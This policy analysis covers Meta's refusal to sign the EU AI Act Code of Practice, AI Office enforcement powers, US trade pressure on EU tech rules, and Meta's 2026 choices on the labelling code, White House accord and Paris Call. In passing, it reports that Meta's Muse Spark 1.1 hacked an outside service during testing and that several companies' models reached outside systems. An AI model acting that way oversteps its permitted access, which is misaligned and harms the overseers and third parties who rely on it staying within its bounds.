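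The Commission refused the pause, as ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported. The signatories got part of what they wanted in 2026, when an EU amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

Kaplan had supporters in German industry, including the chief executives of Siemens and SAP, two of the companies missing from the list. In July 2025 they said the EU should revise the law itself, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Siemens's Roland Busch had refused to sign a letter asking for a postponement because he thought it did not go far enough.

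### What other developers did

The Center for AI Safety, which welcomed the Code, expected the leading companies to sign to reduce their legal uncertainty, and it was nearly right. At about the time Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters "it's likely we will sign", in an interview excerpted in BHRRC's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, plus xAI for one chapter. The table also includes the AI Pact's list as of July 2026.

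| Developer | AI Pact | Code: transparency and copyright | Code: safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Signed, with reservations |
| Anthropic | Not signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
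| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Anthropic and Mistral stayed out of the Pact but signed the Code, so declining the first did not commit a company to declining the second. Mistral's signature weakens the argument that the Code is unworkable for developers of open models, although Meta releases models on a larger scale.

Google and xAI shared some of Meta's objections, but both signed at least part of the Code. Google signed all of it and published its concerns. xAI said that parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and signed only the safety chapter. Meta could also have signed only that chapter, or only the other two. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that the Commission had confirmed before Kaplan's post that companies could opt out of chapters. Either Meta objected to something in all three chapters, or it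 did not want its name on the Code at all. Kaplan's opening line about Europe's "wrong path" suggests that the refusal was at least partly a political statement, made while the Trump administration was criticising European technology rules.

Nvidia, ByteDance and DeepSeek have not signed the Code either. But among the large American companies that had taken a public position on the Code, only Meta refused all of it.

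### The cost of refusing

Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it must still comply with the AI Act. It must show by other means that it meets Articles 53 and 55, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing. The Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and it promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement all of it.

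Meta's refusal is as easy to reverse as signing would have been, because the Code has no deadline for signing and companies can withdraw at any time.

The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2026. Its powers now come from four articles of the Act, which 高 (2026) sets out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so 3% would have been nearly $5 billion.

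The AI Office may struggle to use these powers widely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but draft rules may give it more time. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

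The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, infers from them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This supports the worry that the Code would become the standard for all providers.

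Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not say which companies had received the requests. Those about security went to developers of the most advanced models. Those about copyright went to more than 30 companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them.

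In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code, for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk does not mention any questions to Meta, although its model Muse Spark 1.1 had also hacked an outside service during testing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission has publicly responded more to incidents than to whether a company signed the Code, and the extra scrutiny of non-signatories is so far hard to see.

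Some politicians and campaigners want the Commission to go further. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of an OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two other members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code, up to fines and removal from the market. They were writing about the whole industry, not Meta in particular, but they also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves, which matters most for a company that has chosen its own method of compliance.

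### Meta's own route to compliance

Meta has published at least two documents that show its method. One is the Article 53 training-data summary for Muse Spark, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), last updated on 8 July. In it, Meta discloses that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and on people's conversations with its AI. Meta also answers "No" to the template's question about whether the provider has signed the Code.

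Refusing the Code makes a practical difference in the copyright part of the summary. Meta had to describe how it respects rights-holders who have opted out of data mining, including which opt-out signals it recognises. It answered with a link to its developer pages about web crawlers and a note that these may change. A publisher cannot tell from the summary whether Meta will honour a particular signal.

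That is poor disclosure, but signatories have not done much better. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, grades the Muse Spark summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. In AIAL's comparison of providers, *GPAI Training Transparency*, Anthropic's recent Claude models mostly have the same two grades and OpenAI's are only slightly better, while the small French signatory Pleias earned an A+ in both categories for one of its summaries. AIAL also listed 46 models, all from companies that signed the Code, that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. The list is preliminary and may partly reflect where the researchers looked, but it does not support the idea that signatories comply better with this duty.

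The other document is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the model's release. Meta tested Muse Spark under its own Advanced AI Scaling Framework and concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels for release in Meta AI". The Center for AI Safety had pointed out that the Code's safety chapter partly formalises what leading companies already did, such as publishing safety frameworks and model reports. Meta therefore does some of what the chapter requires without having signed it. But Meta wrote its framework and can rewrite it, whereas a signatory has promised the AI Office to follow a procedure that outsiders drew up.

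## Alignment with the Trump administration in 2025 and selective signing in 2026

Six months before Kaplan refused to sign the Code of Practice, Meta began asking the US government for help against foreign regulators. It complained mostly about content moderation, competition law and fines, and only occasionally about AI.

### Meta's appeals and Washington's measures

On 7 January 2025, five days after Clegg announced his departure, Zuckerberg posted a video promising to "work with President Trump to push back on governments around the world". The video, transcribed in full in Hendrix (2025), *Transcript*, was about content moderation. Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. He accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" and said its laws made it "difficult to build anything innovative there",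 which was the closest he came to mentioning AI regulation. On Fox News the same morning, Kaplan named AI as something Meta wanted to work on with the new administration, but he was talking about keeping America's lead in technology and did not mention European rules in that answer.

Three days later, Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the EU had fined technology companies more than $30 billion over ten or twenty years, according to European Newsroom's *Belligerent Big Tech puts the EU on the defensive*, and he likened this to a tariff. TechRadar's *Zuckerberg asks Trump to stop US companies from having to pay* quotes him as saying that defending America's strongest companies "should be part of the US strategy going forward". These fines came from competition and data protection law, not from the AI Act, which the Commission could not yet enforce against model providers.

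The comparison with a tariff is loose, because an importer pays a tariff whatever it does, while a company pays a fine for breaking a rule and can challenge the fine in court. Zuckerberg would have a better argument if the EU wrote or enforced its rules so that they mainly hit American companies. Meyer (2025), in *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*, accepted that the EU's competition and content laws for large platforms affect American companies disproportionately, but thought this was most likely because those companies dominate the European market. The Commission had also opened cases against the Chinese companies TikTok and AliExpress.

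Kaplan was more specific at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February. He said a company facing discrimination abroad should raise the matter with its home government, and added, "I think we will do that with President Trump". At the time, Meta was waiting for a decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on its practice of charging users who refused targeted advertising.

Five days later Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). It made tariffs a standing response to any foreign fine, tax or other burden on American companies that the administration considered discriminatory or disproportionate. Trump gave his officials several tasks:

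- decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of six countries, including France, Italy and Spain, which tax large online companies on their local business;
- investigate whether EU or British rules push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech;
- set up a process through which American businesses can report harmful foreign taxes and regulations.

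The memorandum does not mention AI or Meta. The accompanying fact sheet named two EU laws, the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online content. Both "will face scrutiny from the Administration", according to the fact sheet as quoted by ACT, a trade association for app developers. But Trump told officials to consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, a category broad enough to include the AI Act.

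The Commission's fine against Meta under the DMA in April 2025 was separate from American criticism of the Code of Practice, which concerned AI. On 1 August, two weeks after Kaplan's refusal, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta had just declined, but the administration had a point about pressure, because companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

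On 25 August Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose regulations sought to "harm" American technology. He did not name the EU, but SpaceDaily identified the DSA and the DMA as the European rules that angered him.

Among Washington's measures, only the criticism of the Code was directly about AI. Trump's memorandum and tariff threat were mainly about tax, competition and content. Zuckerberg later made a different appeal, on AI, in an essay of August 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, he wanted Washington to remove hurdles that put American open models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, for example in access to training data.

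### Coordination or shared interests

Meta openly asked for American help, and Trump then offered it to the whole industry. It is much harder to show that Meta and Trump worked together on any particular measure.

There is some evidence for coordination. Kaplan said that Meta would take its complaints to Trump, and the memorandum created a formal way for companies to do this. Its investigation into content moderation also matches the complaint Zuckerberg made six weeks earlier. Zuckerberg reportedly met Trump shortly before the August threat, which would be better evidence, but the meeting remains unconfirmed and would not by itself show what Zuckerberg asked for.

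On the other hand, Trump had his own reasons. His first administration opened investigations into digital services taxes in 2019 and 2020, long before Meta's change of tone. Elon Musk, who was closer to him than Zuckerberg was, had also attacked the DSA. The memorandum also took up complaints that matter more to other companies, such as complaints about rules that make streaming services pay for local productions. A letter of 30 July 2025 from the Office of Representative LaHood (2025) urged Trump to use the trade negotiations to remove "discriminatory features" of the DMA.

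Brookings' *Are tariffs Big Tech’s new tool against EU regulation?* (2025), written three weeks before the memorandum, described an "alignment" between the aims of large technology companies and Trump's approach to tariffs. The evidence supports little more than that. Meta encouraged a policy that Trump would probably have pursued anyway and that mostly did not concern AI.

### What the Commission defended and what it changed

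The Commission's public answer hardly changed. In January 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that companies offering services in the EU must follow EU law, wherever they are based. In February Virkkunen called the digital rules "the same rules for everybody", and competition commissioner Teresa Ribera ruled out changing Europe's laws to avoid a trade war. In August, a few days before Trump's threat, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that Brussels had "kept these issues out of the trade negotiations" and that its freedom to regulate was not up for debate.

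The Commission's conduct was less firm. European Newsroom reported in January, citing people close to the matter, that the office of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had frozen plans to fine Apple for fear of damaging relations with Trump. Ribera then promised decisions on Apple and Meta for March, and they came in April. The pressure may have delayed the fines, but it did not prevent them.

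Meyer describes two concessions the Commission made on AI in February 2025. It withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI systems, and Virkkunen said it would ease some of the tougher reporting requirements in the draft Code. The draft had gone well beyond the wording of the AI Act. For example, it would have required developers to detail how many of a model's parameters are active when it generates an answer.

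Virkkunen denied that the Commission was giving in to the Americans and said that Europe wanted to cut red tape for its own reasons. This is plausible, since European AI companies had also criticised the draft, and a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had blamed bureaucracy for Europe's weak competitiveness. American pressure may also have contributed, and the timing fits both explanations. The promise to soften the Code did not win Meta over.

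The larger change was the 2026 omnibus. Negotiations collapsed in early May, but the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising. Xinhua reports that the amendment postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

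There is little reason to credit Meta with this postponement. European companies had used the "Stop the Clock" letter to ask for a delay, and the omnibus did not change the enforcement date for the rules that matter most to Meta, those on general-purpose models.

### Three voluntary agreements in 2026

Meta signed two of the three agreements below. All three are voluntary, but the content-labelling code supports duties that are already law.

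| | EU content-labelling code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and Meta's choice | July 2026: signed the section for providers | 29 September 2026: signed | 9 November 2026: not signed |
| Main demands | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and a free tool to detect them | Monitoring of models, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Disclosure of risks, outside evaluation "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting |
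| Who checks | The AI Office and national authorities | The company's own staff and board, and an outside auditor or evaluator | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Cost of a breach | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the AI Act's labelling rules | No legal penalty | No stated penalty |

### The content-labelling code

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce, and the content-labelling code describes how. Signatories must mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark for text passages of more than 200 tokens. Signatories must also offer a free tool for detecting their marks, and by February 2027 they must make detection work across companies.

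Meta announced its signature on 28 July 2026, five days before the labelling rules took effect. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Meta's head of European public policy, Reinisch, linked the decision to labels the company had been developing since February 2024. Reinisch also warned against "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" that would overwhelm people and add "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Google had given a similar warning when it signed four days earlier.

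PPC Land points out that a company can reject the Code of Practice for models and accept the one on labelling without contradicting itself, because the two cover different duties. Labelling was also never a point of conflict. Zuckerberg and Breton had agreed on watermarking in 2023, and Meta was already labelling AI-generated content on its platforms.

Even so, the signature rules out some possible reasons for the 2025 refusal. Independent experts drafted both codes, and both give companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta therefore has no objection in principle to signing an EU code under that law. It also signed only part of the 2026 code, an option it had turned down in 2025. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta as a signatory to the section for providers, but not the one for "deployers", who use AI systems and must visibly label deepfakes and some published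 text. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made the same choice.

The choice matters for advertising, where more than 8 million advertisers use Meta's AI tools. Under the AI Act, an advertiser who makes an ad with them is a deployer and has to add any visible label. Meta's announcement does not mention a setting to help advertisers do this.

Signing the code gives Meta more predictability. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to prove that their own methods are good enough. Meta can still be fined for breaching Article 50, as can companies that have not signed.

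### The White House accord

Trump published the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, alongside leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

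1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

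This overlaps with the safety chapter of the Code of Practice that Meta had refused to sign. The accord is broader in one respect, because it calls for outside assessment as a general rule, while the Code requires it only in some cases. Kaplan may have had the Code's requirement in mind when he said the Code went beyond the AI Act, and Meta now accepts a version of that requirement.

The accord's auditors assess a company's controls, while the Code's evaluators help to test the model itself. The larger difference is that a signatory of the Code answers to the AI Office, whereas the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord also has nothing like the Code's copyright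 chapter.

Meta may have signed the accord because it accepts safety measures as long as no regulator enforces them, or because it had come to see more value in outside checks. In the fourteen months between its refusal and the accord, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "is a start", and its text says that laws may eventually make sense. The second explanation would be more credible if Meta supported such a law or published what its auditors found.

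### The Paris Call

Six weeks later Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. Neither list includes Meta, Google or the United States, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

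The declaration calls for more openness than the accord. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the promise of outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak to be effective.

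Meta has not given a public reason, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One possible obstacle is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The White House accord contains no such promise. A company that had refused the Code might worry that regulators would treat it as one of those standards. But Google signed the Code, so this worry would not explain Google's absence.

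The passage on open models is a less likely obstacle. It asks developers to acknowledge the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, which is easier when they can download the model. This would concern Meta, which had announced in August that it would release the parameters of its advanced model Muse Spark 1.2. But the passage also calls for preserving the benefits of open models, and Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs signed.

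Meta may also have preferred to follow the American government. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call; Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta did not. Meta's absence is therefore weak evidence of special hostility to European initiatives. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, so Meta could still join.
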